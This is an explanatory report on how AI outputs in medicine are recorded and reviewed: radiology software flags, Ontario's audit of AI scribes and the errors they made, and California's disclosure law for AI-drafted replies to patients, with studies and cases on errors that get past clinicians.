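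In the United States, the main professional advice is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college approved in 2026 with a society for imaging informatics. It tells practices to keep an inventory of their models with version numbers and to decide how their retention policy applies to AI results. It advises against permanently storing AI output that a radiologist has not incorporated into the usual reporting process. Its only advice on the radiologist's report is that practices should consider whether the report mentions the AI output and any disagreement with it, though it notes that some states may require the report to mention the output. The college also cautions against using the document in litigation to judge a doctor's decisions.

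Leaving the AI out of the report doesn't necessarily hide a disagreement with it. The American College of Radiology (2026) says its quality registry, Assess-AI, uses a language model to extract findings from anonymised reports and compares them with the AI's results. Hospitals can then look up the cases that don't match, though a plaintiff's lawyer may or may not be able to obtain the data.

### Should the radiologist write it down?

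A note such as "AI flag reviewed, no bleed" proves that the radiologist knew about the warning, and a lawyer can read it aloud to the jury, so the worry about recording disagreements is understandable. At a European radiology congress in March 2026, some of the audience feared that such records would be used against them, according to Carey (2026), in *ECR*. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and consultant, answered that trends matter more than single cases. He said that if a whole department keeps disagreeing with the software, the software probably has a problem, but one radiologist who is always alone in disagreeing may be the problem.

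The fear makes most sense at a hospital that discards the AI's marks, because the radiologist's note might then be the only evidence that the AI flagged anything. If the hospital archives the marks, the plaintiff already has that evidence, and saying nothing in the report only leaves out the radiologist's explanation. Discarding the marks has its own risks. Berz describes English cases about missing evidence. In one, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, and the court viewed its arguments sceptically and the worker's evidence more favourably. In another, the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant, who had no duty to keep it. She thinks the same reasoning could apply to AI outputs, and advises doctors to record how they weighed them.

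Neither mock-jury experiment included a radiologist who had written down a reason for disagreeing with the AI, so it is unknown how much a good reason would help. The double-read result suggests that jurors respond to signs of independent thought, and a specific written reason would be one. A bare "disagree with AI" is probably the worst entry, because it proves that the radiologist knew about the flag but records no reasoning.

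The benefit to the patient is clearer. If the report in the mock case had read "Software flagged left temporal region; reviewed, looks like an artefact from bone, no bleed", the doctor about to give t-PA could have asked a colleague to check that spot first, whereas an hour later the note would have been useful only in a lawsuit.

The strongest practical objection to explaining every disagreement is the number of flags. In the worked example, a radiologist who explained every false alarm would write 99 explanations for each 1,000 scans. Parikh and Lexa report that some radiologists already write such statements, and warn that the habit slows them down and causes resentment. It could also produce stock phrases, as menus of override reasons do in alert systems. A reasonable compromise would be to save every flag and the software version automatically in the archive. Radiologists would then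 have to give a reason only when the flag, if correct, would change treatment, as in the brain bleed case.

### Defensive testing

A radiologist can also avoid the problem by agreeing with the software. Baird fears that the incentives push that way: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then face anxiety and further tests, and care costs everyone more. In the worked example, a radiologist who never contradicted a flag would send 99 people with normal scans for follow-up to catch 87 with a real abnormality.

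The 2023 study by Bernstein and colleagues offers some evidence that keeping records adds to this pressure. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the images first without AI and then with results they believed came from real software. The researchers had written the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, with eight false alarms and four misses. In some sessions they told the radiologists the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that they would be deleted.

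| Session | Unnecessary follow-up on the eight false alarms | Missed cancers on the four false all-clears |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI results kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Wrong advice caused far more errors than record-keeping did. The difference between keeping and deleting records was statistically significant for false alarms (p = 0.03) but not for misses. The false-alarm difference was also very small, at 5.5 percentage points, or about two of the 40 readings that five radiologists made of the eight false alarms in each session. Nobody in the study could be sued, and a real threat of litigation might have a larger effect.

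Bernstein and colleagues present deleting the AI results as one way to limit the harm from incorrect AI, but deletion would also destroy evidence that a patient, or a radiologist with a good defence, might need later. Drawing a box around the suspicious area looks like the better remedy. When the results were kept and the area was boxed, the radiologists ordered no more unnecessary scans than when they expected the results to be deleted, and they missed fewer cancers than when the results were kept without a box. The session with the box always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

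## AI scribes: Ontario's audit and the draft that becomes the record

An AI scribe writes the text of the record itself, whereas an alert or flag only appears beside it. The scribe works from a conversation, which nobody can review later unless someone kept a recording. By contrast, a hospital that deletes an AI tool's marks on a scan still has the scan, and another radiologist can read it again. In May 2026, Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, reported that all 20 scribe systems the province had approved for its clinicians had made errors in a test before approval.

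### From the conversation to the signed note

Most scribes work in five steps:

1. The clinician starts an app on a phone or computer, which records the conversation and usually sends the audio to the vendor.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
3. A large language model, software that generates text, turns the transcript into a draft. The draft usually has separate sections for the history, the examination, test results, and the assessment and plan.
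4. The clinician reads the draft, puts some or all of it into the record and edits it.
5. The clinician signs the note.

*For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider health care, cites a comparison in which the draft note took about a minute after a 15-minute visit. Some clinicians use only the sections they find reliable, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*.

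Errors can enter at the second step or the third. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes in *One note in three*. One scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine, probably because of a mishearing. In another consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. Speech recognition had transcribed the words, but the language model had missed the correction.

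The process can leave four files behind, and only the signed note has a predictable life:

| File | Who usually holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note | The hospital or practice | At least five years in US hospitals that take part in Medicare |
| Draft and edit history | The record system, the vendor or both | Depends on the product and the contract |
| Transcript | The vendor, sometimes with access for the clinician | Depends on the product and the contract |
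| Audio | The vendor | Depends on the product and the contract |

*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) notes that products differ in what they retain by default. Drafts can last for many months. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drew on drafts and signed notes spanning more than ten months at the University of California, Irvine. But a hospital can't count on getting such data. In a trial at the University of California, Davis, the vendor could supply note-by-note editing figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes because of technical problems.

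An AI scribe produces a different note each time it runs, even on the same visit, according to Healthcare Dive, so rerunning the audio will not recover a lost draft.

### Ontario's two test consultations

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition for scribe vendors with OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools, and two health bodies. Since April 2025 clinicians have been able to buy from the approved list, although they may also choose other products. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the agency sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their own software and returned the notes, and medical professionals judged whether each note was accurate and complete. They found these errors among the 20 systems that won approval:

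| Error | Systems |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation | 17 |
| Missed some or all of those details in both consultations | 6 |

The AI scribes invented blood tests and a therapy referral that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes described the patient as anxious or included the finding "no masses found", although neither subject had come up.

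These errors did little to hurt a vendor's chances of approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. A vendor needed 371 points in total but had no minimum on any one criterion, so it could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The conditions also favoured the vendors, who produced the notes offline, with no live demonstration, and only had to attest that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. The errors were therefore in notes that vendors chose to submit when seeking a place on the list.

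Spence recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and controls on bias, and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weights but accepted minimum scores. Its stated purpose for the minimums is to emphasise security and privacy, with no mention of accuracy.

OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to review the drafts, but the scribes were not required to make doctors attest that they had. Spence recommended that vendors add this step. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to work with vendors on whether it was feasible.

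### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said that practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision and that the errors had occurred only in testing, according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. The evaluators did use simulated recordings, and no real patient's record was involved, but the products they tested were the ones that went on the approved list. Spence replied that her own doctor had recently used a scribe during her visit, and that she had asked the doctor to check the transcript.

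Officials also said they had no reports of patient harm from AI scribes, which roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians use, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. This is weak reassurance because a false sentence in a signed note looks like the doctor's own mistake, and a patient harmed by it would have little reason to report the software.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who wrote a report on AI in Canadian health care, offered a better criticism. He told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that everyone already knew scribes from 2024 invented things, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Two recordings of old products are poor evidence of how today's products perform. But Falk's second point makes safety depend entirely on the clinician's review, and Ontario had no way to tell whether clinicians were doing it.

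*If AI scribes were the test run*, a Healthy Debate article by Ontario doctors who use scribes, argues that headlines about invented content missed the main finding, which was how far Supply Ontario relied on vendors' unverified claims. The Auditor General reported that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no outside security audit or certification.

### "No masses found"

In an invented case, a 54-year-old woman sees her family doctor about bloating and tiredness. They talk for nine minutes and the doctor orders blood tests. Neither mentions an examination, but the scribe's draft includes the line "Abdomen soft, no masses found." The doctor signs it that evening along with 20 other notes. Seven weeks later the woman is still bloated and sees the doctor's colleague, who reads the line and decides that an ultrasound can wait. In the spring a scan shows a tumour on her ovary.

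Her lawyer might obtain any of the four files, and each would answer a different part of the question:

| File | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note | A normal examination over the doctor's signature | Whether anyone examined her, and that software wrote the line |
| Draft and edit history | The line was in the draft and the doctor left it alone | Whether the doctor read it |
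| Transcript | Nobody spoke about an examination | Whether the doctor examined her in silence, or the speech recognition dropped some words |
| Audio | Nine minutes of unbroken talk, or a pause and the sound of someone climbing onto a couch | What the doctor's hands found |

The doctor may say that she examined the patient without talking. If that is true, the software made up a finding that happened to be correct. Only the audio is much help in deciding whether to believe her. If the edit history shows that the doctor typed the line herself, the scribe didn't write it and the vendor is not at fault.

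Telephone consultations remove this doubt, because the doctor can't physically examine the patient. Fox and colleagues found examination findings in notes from ten consultations in which the transcript ruled out an examination. In one, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the scribe's note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

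All of this would come too late for the woman in the example. The colleague had only the signed note, and few people open an edit history during a ten-minute appointment. The doctor could have protected them both by deleting the line or, if she had done the examination, by stating her findings aloud so that the scribe could include them in the draft.

Once the draft is discovered, her lawyer might also sue the vendor for selling a product that invents findings. The vendor would presumably argue, as HeartWise did in Alabama, that its software supplied information and the doctor made the judgment. A doctor who signed 21 notes in one evening would have trouble disputing that.

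### How often drafts are wrong

Two recordings per system are too few to establish an error rate. As a rough guide, if every system were equally likely to invent something in any note, the finding that nine of 20 systems did so in at least one of their two notes would imply that about one note in four contained invented information.

Doctors using a scribe with real patients reported a lower figure. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the Davis trial, in which 31 doctors used a scribe for two months in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. The doctors found something missing in 18% of the drafts and something invented in 11.5%. They judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to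 start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

If the same share held across all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained an error of that kind. The real number could be higher, because the doctors were volunteers who judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. They could easily have forgotten a detail that the draft also left out.

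The products have changed since then, but the problem remains. In June and August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through their three scribes, producing 565 notes. The consultations were mostly recordings, some with actors as patients. An AI model searched every note for errors, then two models from different companies tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. Of 5,898 suspected errors, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error. Two doctors checked separate samples without knowing which findings had survived. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other 12 of 12.

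The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another scribe replaced an inaudible patient name with "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. The scribes had no access to patient records, whereas many hospitals would fill in the name automatically. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

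The rate also depends a lot on how strict the reviewer is. On a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues replaced the instruction to refute anything arguable with one to apply the standard of an informal check before signing. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, with the same model and the same evidence. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates learns very little unless the same people counted both in the same way. For omissions, both teams counted the share of notes affected, and their results are close, at 15.4% for Fox and 18% for Taylor.

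In a study at the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same five recorded visits. Thirty raters who didn't know which notes were which scored the human notes higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The comparison probably favored the clinicians slightly, because they were writing for a study and not at the end of a full clinic. The study also tested the AI drafts without any human editing.

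There is less evidence of errors that got past a clinician. Healthwatch England, a patients' organisation, described a case in which an AI tool recorded that a patient had demyelination, a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, when the scan had shown none. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that patients caught this and similar errors themselves. Such reports can't show how often these errors occur, and they would miss patients who never read their notes.

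### What clinicians change before signing

Doctors do catch many problems in the drafts. Guo and colleagues compared the drafts and final text of 200 notes that 73 clinicians had edited, and sorted 713 edits by subject. Orders and tests came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%, while changes of style were much rarer. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump" twice a day, which makes no sense for an epilepsy drug, to 500 mg.

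*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that when clinicians replaced part of an AI draft, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. If a doctor changes "due to" to "likely due to", the next doctor can see that the diagnosis is still uncertain. A note signed without changes may therefore sound more confident than the doctor was.

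In the Davis trial, doctors changed 9% of the words in the median note, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They signed 14.9% of the notes without changing a word. They may still have read these notes, because the doctors who rated drafts found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of those they rated. Taylor and colleagues did not match the ratings to the editing figures, so readers can't tell from their data whether the unedited notes were correct.

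Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, since the doctor has to notice something that isn't on the page. *For the record* cites earlier research in which human review cut the share of notes drafted by speech recognition that had a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. But professional transcriptionists edited those notes before the doctors signed them, whereas an AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to the doctor.

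### What doctors gain

Crawford said that Ontario doctors who use scribes save five to seven hours a week on average. The best American evidence suggests a much smaller saving. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centres and compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who gained access to a scribe and the rest. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the scribe group spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Time spent in the system outside working hours did not change significantly.

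Saving 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours comes to 80 minutes over a 40-hour week. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved about 27 minutes per eight hours, or a little over two hours a week. Ontario's family doctors may differ from clinicians at American teaching hospitals, but the gap between these savings and the minister's figure is large enough to suggest that the minister's figure rests on doctors' own estimates.

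In a randomised trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, those using the AI scribe Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with doctors who had no scribe, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) also reports signs of less burnout and a lighter mental load with both scribes. The doctors said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

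Doctors may value the reduced mental effort more than the time saved. *Scaling Up* (2026), from the C.D. Howe Institute, reports that in an evaluation of Canada's national scribe programme, about 90% of clinicians called the tool valuable, about 80% reported significantly less mental effort and a similar share felt more engaged with their patients. A doctor who looks at the patient instead of the keyboard may well notice more. These benefits are a good reason to keep scribes, but they depend partly on doctors reviewing the drafts quickly, and quick review lets false statements through.

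### Does a click prove that the doctor read the draft?

Official guidance treats the clinician's review as the main protection against scribe errors. Atiku analysed 74 documents from regulators, governments and health systems and found that they repeatedly treat the software's text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed and authenticated it, a pattern he calls the "drafting fiction". The guidance does not define reasonable verification, and Atiku wants future versions to define it and give clinicians protected time for it.

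The attestation Spence recommends would add an explicit statement to the signature, reminding doctors of their duty as they sign. A doctor who usually signs without reading might hesitate before making a false statement. It would also be inexpensive. But Spence cited no evidence that attestation reduces errors, and there is good reason to doubt that any reduction would last. In the kidney alert trial, entering a compulsory reason sometimes became just another click. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that clinicians may spend less effort on review as they come to rely on scribes, according to Healthcare Dive.

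In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. Approving a draft takes one click, and that click leaves the same record whether or not the doctor spent time editing.

Other traces are better evidence of whether a doctor read the draft. If the audit log shows that she opened a long note and signed it six seconds later, she can't have read it with care. A long interval proves much less, since she may have been on the phone. Edits show that she read at least the part she changed. Vendors often have the best data. Abridge, a large scribe company, monitors clinicians' edits after it deploys a new model, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). A hospital could use this kind of data to find doctors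 who have stopped editing their drafts, but it would have to compare the drafts with the transcripts before concluding that anything was wrong.

Specific questions would probably work better than a general attestation that the doctor has reviewed the note. Healthcare Dive reports that experts recommend prompts to confirm medications, doses and allergies, and these cover the largest group of errors in Fox's test. Software could also display the prompt "The draft records an abdominal examination. Did you do one?" when the transcript contains no sign of an examination. The woman's doctor would have found that harder to click past than a general review box, at least if such prompts appeared rarely.

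In court, an attestation would probably help the vendor and the hospital more than the doctor. She is already responsible for what she signs, so attesting adds little to her defence, but the vendor could point to the attestation as proof that a clinician had independently checked the text. A doctor who attested to reading a note and then admitted in testimony that she hadn't would be worse off than one who had only signed it.

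### Keeping or deleting the drafts, transcripts and audio

With all four files, a hospital can tell whether an error came from the speech recognition, the language model or the doctor. It can also check a sample of notes against what people actually said, which is the only way to learn how well review is working. The files would also help patients dispute their notes. A woman who reads online that she was examined, and says she wasn't, currently has only her memory as evidence against a signed record.

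The transcript can also help the doctor. Omissions were the most common error in the Davis trial, and scribes sometimes leave out advice. Fox and colleagues found notes in which a warning to seek urgent help had become part of a routine follow-up instruction. If the patient later claims that nobody warned her, the transcript may be the doctor's best evidence of the warning.

Privacy is the main argument for deletion. A recording contains everything said, including remarks about the patient's marriage or employer that the doctor may not have thought worth writing in the note. A voice can also identify a person, so removing the name doesn't make a recording anonymous. The Auditor General of Ontario described a privacy breach that occurred at a hospital in September 2024, before the approved list existed. A former staff member's unapproved AI transcription tool recorded a meeting where staff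 discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former employees.

Patients have begun to sue over AI scribe recordings. Hughes's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports a proposed class action of 8 April 2026, in which the plaintiffs accuse the two Californian health systems of using Abridge to record visits without consent. National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* describes a case against Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania. The plaintiffs there concede that patients heard about the AI tool but allege that nobody told them the vendor could keep their conversations for commercial purposes. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* covers the newest suit, which a mother filed against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio on 20 November. She alleges that the vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used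 data from the visits to improve its models. The courts have not ruled on whether these allegations are true.

All three suits concern consent and the vendor's use of the data, not errors in notes. Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer it interviewed, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such cases take a long time to surface.

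Discovery gives hospitals and doctors another reason to delete the scribe's files. A patient's lawyer can compare the transcript with the note and question the doctor under oath about every difference, though many will be innocent because a good note leaves out most of the conversation. Radiologists made the same argument for discarding the marks made by early detection software. It is no stronger here, because without the files the doctor can't show that the mistake began with the scribe.

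A hospital can set different rules for each file because the files don't all carry the same risk. The draft contains little that isn't in the signed note, so a hospital could keep it as long as the note, along with the edit history and software version, with almost no added privacy risk. Standards for labelling AI text could allow the note itself to include some of this information. Audio is the most intrusive file and the strongest candidate for early deletion. The transcript falls between the two. Keeping it for a few months would give patients time to read their notes and object, and give the hospital time to check a sample.

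This schedule would be less useful in lawsuits. Joshua Sampson's widow sued almost two years after he died, and a transcript kept for a few months would have been deleted by then. The hospital would still have the draft, which shows who wrote a line but not whether anything anyone said supported it. If a patient complains within those months, the hospital would need to stop the deletion of her files at once. The vendor usually holds the audio and the transcript, so the contract has to let the hospital order that.

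## AI-drafted replies to patients and California's disclosure law

An AI scribe writes its draft after a conversation in which the doctor took part, but a record system can draft an answer to a patient's written question before any clinician has thought about the problem. Patients send these questions through portals, which are websites or apps that also show them their records. The clinician then sends the answer under their own name, and the patient may act on it the same evening.

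### From the patient's question to the reply

Portal messages increased by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages*. Epic responded by building OpenAI's models into the inbox where clinicians read these messages, and more than 100 health systems now use generative AI to handle them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

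When a patient's message arrives, the record system sends it to a language model, often with information from the patient's chart, and the model's draft reply appears in the clinician's inbox. At NYU Langone Health in New York, clinicians could start with the draft, begin a reply from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. A clinician who starts with the draft can rewrite it, change a word or send it as it is, but the patient sees an ordinary message from the clinician each time unless the clinic adds a notice.

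### Six oncologists, with and without a draft

Chen, Guevara and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tested how an AI draft changes a doctor's answer to a patient (*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, The Lancet Digital Health, 2024). GPT-4 wrote 100 short cases of cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists took 26 cases each. They first answered as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's draft answers until they were fit to send. Two other doctors sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage the symptom at home.

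The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts did not differ significantly in content mix from the unedited ones (p = 0.81), but they did differ significantly from the replies the same doctors wrote alone (p < 0.0001). Compared with the doctors' own replies, the AI drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions on what to do if things got worse, but were less likely to include an instruction to come in or a description of what the doctor would do next.

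Some of this change is harmless and may even be welcome, since a doctor who types 34 words between appointments leaves out advice she would happily give if somebody else typed it. But the doctors also agreed more with one another. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on content with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.10 for the unaided replies and 0.52 for the edited drafts. They see greater consistency as a possible benefit, but they also suspect that doctors adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to phrase their own. Two doctors who send the same advice after reading the same draft have not given independent opinions. The researchers hid the source of the messages from the doctors, so having a ready-made text may explain the shift just as well as trust in a machine does.

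In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors thought the unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one they thought it could cause death. Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was, and few got the medical facts wrong.

An invented case shows why nobody could find this influence in the messages a clinic sends. A man having chemotherapy writes that his calf is swollen and sore. Without a draft, his doctor would have written, "Please come in today, we need to rule out a clot." The AI draft has four friendly paragraphs about raising the leg and drinking water, and ends by telling him to get in touch if the swelling gets worse. She corrects the name of one of his drugs and sends it. The message looks more careful than the one she would have written, but it doesn't tell him to come in, and only someone with her unaided answer could notice the omission. Chen and colleagues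 had an unaided answer for every case. In ordinary practice the doctor never writes one, so even a clinic that keeps every draft can find out only what she changed.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

Biro and colleagues took another route in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They put mistakes into the drafts themselves, so they already knew what a careful reader should change. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and asked them to review and edit 18 drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained an error:

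- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the patient's symptoms might mean a blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the average physician missed two-thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four, and five noticed the problem with the child. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

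Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. In an edit history, these physicians would appear to have read the draft attentively.

The simulation had no group of physicians who answered the same patients without a draft, so it can't show how many would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis anyway. Some may have held the outdated view on vaccination themselves. The misspelt drug name is the clearest evidence of the draft's effect, because that mistake could come only from the draft. Twenty volunteers in an exercise are also a small sample for estimating a miss rate. But even if the true rate were well below two-thirds, review would still look unreliable.

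Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the bad ones harder to catch, because 14 of the 18 were fine and the physicians may have relaxed. If so, better software will reduce the number of errors but make each remaining error more likely to get through. The software is improving. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where the replies came from. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5, while two systems run by a hospital, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the hospital systems' drafts to need much less editing.

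### What clinicians do with drafts in live use

Both experiments made doctors work from the drafts, but in clinics doctors can ignore them and often do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* draws on the audit logs of 75 staff at NYU Langone from October 2023 to August 2024. The staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and better prompts raised the figure from 12% to 20%. The system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% to which nobody replied.

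Adoption was higher in a Dutch hospital. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies. In 43% of those, they kept more than a tenth of the draft, and when they did, they kept about 86% of it. Roughly a quarter of all replies were therefore written largely by the software.

The time savings are modest or absent:

| Where | What happened to time |
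|---|---|
| NYU Langone | Replies went out 6.76% sooner, with slightly more steps in the inbox |
| Dutch hospital | Quicker writing, but longer reading first, and no overall saving |
| UC San Diego | More time reading, no change in time replying, longer replies |
| Columbia University | Replies went out 29.5% sooner when clinicians used a draft, but 8.6% later overall after the tool arrived |

The San Diego figures, which cover 10,679 replies, come from *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The Columbia figures come from TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. Columbia's 29.5% figure probably overstates the tool's benefit, because clinicians are more likely to use a draft for easy questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway.

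These studies soften the experiments' findings because they show that clinicians discard many drafts and that the San Diego physicians tended to keep the pleasantries and edit the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption across live pilots and a need to edit nearly every draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there compared AI replies with what primary care physicians had written in 146,000 conversations and found frequent mismatches. The project's paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft* (2026), explains that a poor draft can do damage either by taking up the clinician's time with repairs or by reaching the patient unrepaired. On the live evidence, lost time is the more common problem.

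But the logs don't capture all of the draft's influence. A clinician who reads the draft, adopts its description of the problem and then types a new reply would presumably be recorded as not having used it. Doctors in the kidney alert trial did something similar when they closed the pop-up and ordered the treatment themselves.

One remedy is to have clinicians judge the urgency of a message about a symptom before they see the AI's draft, as some radiologists read a scan before seeing the software's marks. The inbox could ask them to choose "today", "this week" or "no visit needed" before it displays the draft. That takes one click and records their judgment about urgency, where Chen and colleagues found most of the dangerous errors. Nobody seems to have tested this on portal messages, and hurried clinicians might start clicking the middle option by default.

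### What AB 3030 requires

California has regulated these messages since 1 January 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken communications to patients about "patient clinical information", meaning information about the patient's health status. Scheduling, billing and other clerical matters fall outside it. Each communication must include clear instructions for reaching a human, and a notice that generative AI produced it. The form of the notice depends on the medium:

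- Letters, emails and similar messages must display it prominently at the beginning.
- Online chats and video must display it throughout.
- Audio messages must include it in spoken form at the start and the end.

Subdivision (b) removes both duties if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the communication. The reviewer can be someone other than the doctor the patient wrote to, but not an unlicensed receptionist. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, and the state can act against facilities and clinics under their licensing laws.

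Assembly member Lisa Calderon, the bill's author, gave trust as her reason for it, arguing that patients can take months to trust a clinician and struggle to understand who they are communicating with. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) also raised a safety concern, that generative AI can invent convincing facts.

The 25 April 2024 version of AB 3030 still required a notice on written messages that a clinician had reviewed, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) for its May meeting. The notice had to state that AI had generated the message and a human had reviewed it. By the time of the board's August *Legislative Analysis* (2024), legislators had amended the bill to exempt reviewed messages. The state's hospital and medical associations were neutral on the amended bill. In their joint letter, the California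 Hospital Association's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), they accepted that patients want to know whether a message came from their doctor or from AI.

### Does review deserve an exemption?

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. It encourages clinics to have a clinician review AI-drafted replies before they are sent, which matters more for safety than a label does. Doctors have long sent letters drafted by a secretary or from a template without telling the patient. Patients would also soon ignore a notice that appeared on almost every message.

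The planted-error simulation casts doubt on the exemption, which treats physician review as a substitute for telling the patient. The 20 physicians read and reviewed 80 faulty drafts between them, as the exercise required, and at least 52 of the drafts (about two-thirds) kept their error. If these had been real messages in California, all of them could have gone out without a notice, including the one about stomach viruses to the family of a child who needed emergency care.

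The statute also doesn't define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum level of review, and it doesn't require an attestation or require the clinic to keep the draft or log who looked at it. According to commentary on LexBlog, it doesn't directly regulate what the messages say either. California's test is stricter in one respect than the FDA's test for exempt decision support, because to meet it a clinician must actually have checked the software's output, not just have been able to. But the clinic doesn't have to be able to prove that the check happened, and a medical board investigating a complaint would depend on whatever the record system happened to log.

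The exemption also covers nearly all drafted replies in practice, because most health systems already require a clinician to review each draft before it goes out. The notice rule therefore mainly affects software that answers patients by itself. The Medical Practice Act, which governs California's doctors, doesn't fill the gap, since it does not require them to tell patients that they use AI, as the Medical Board of California (2026) noted in May. (Other states have written their own disclosure rules.)

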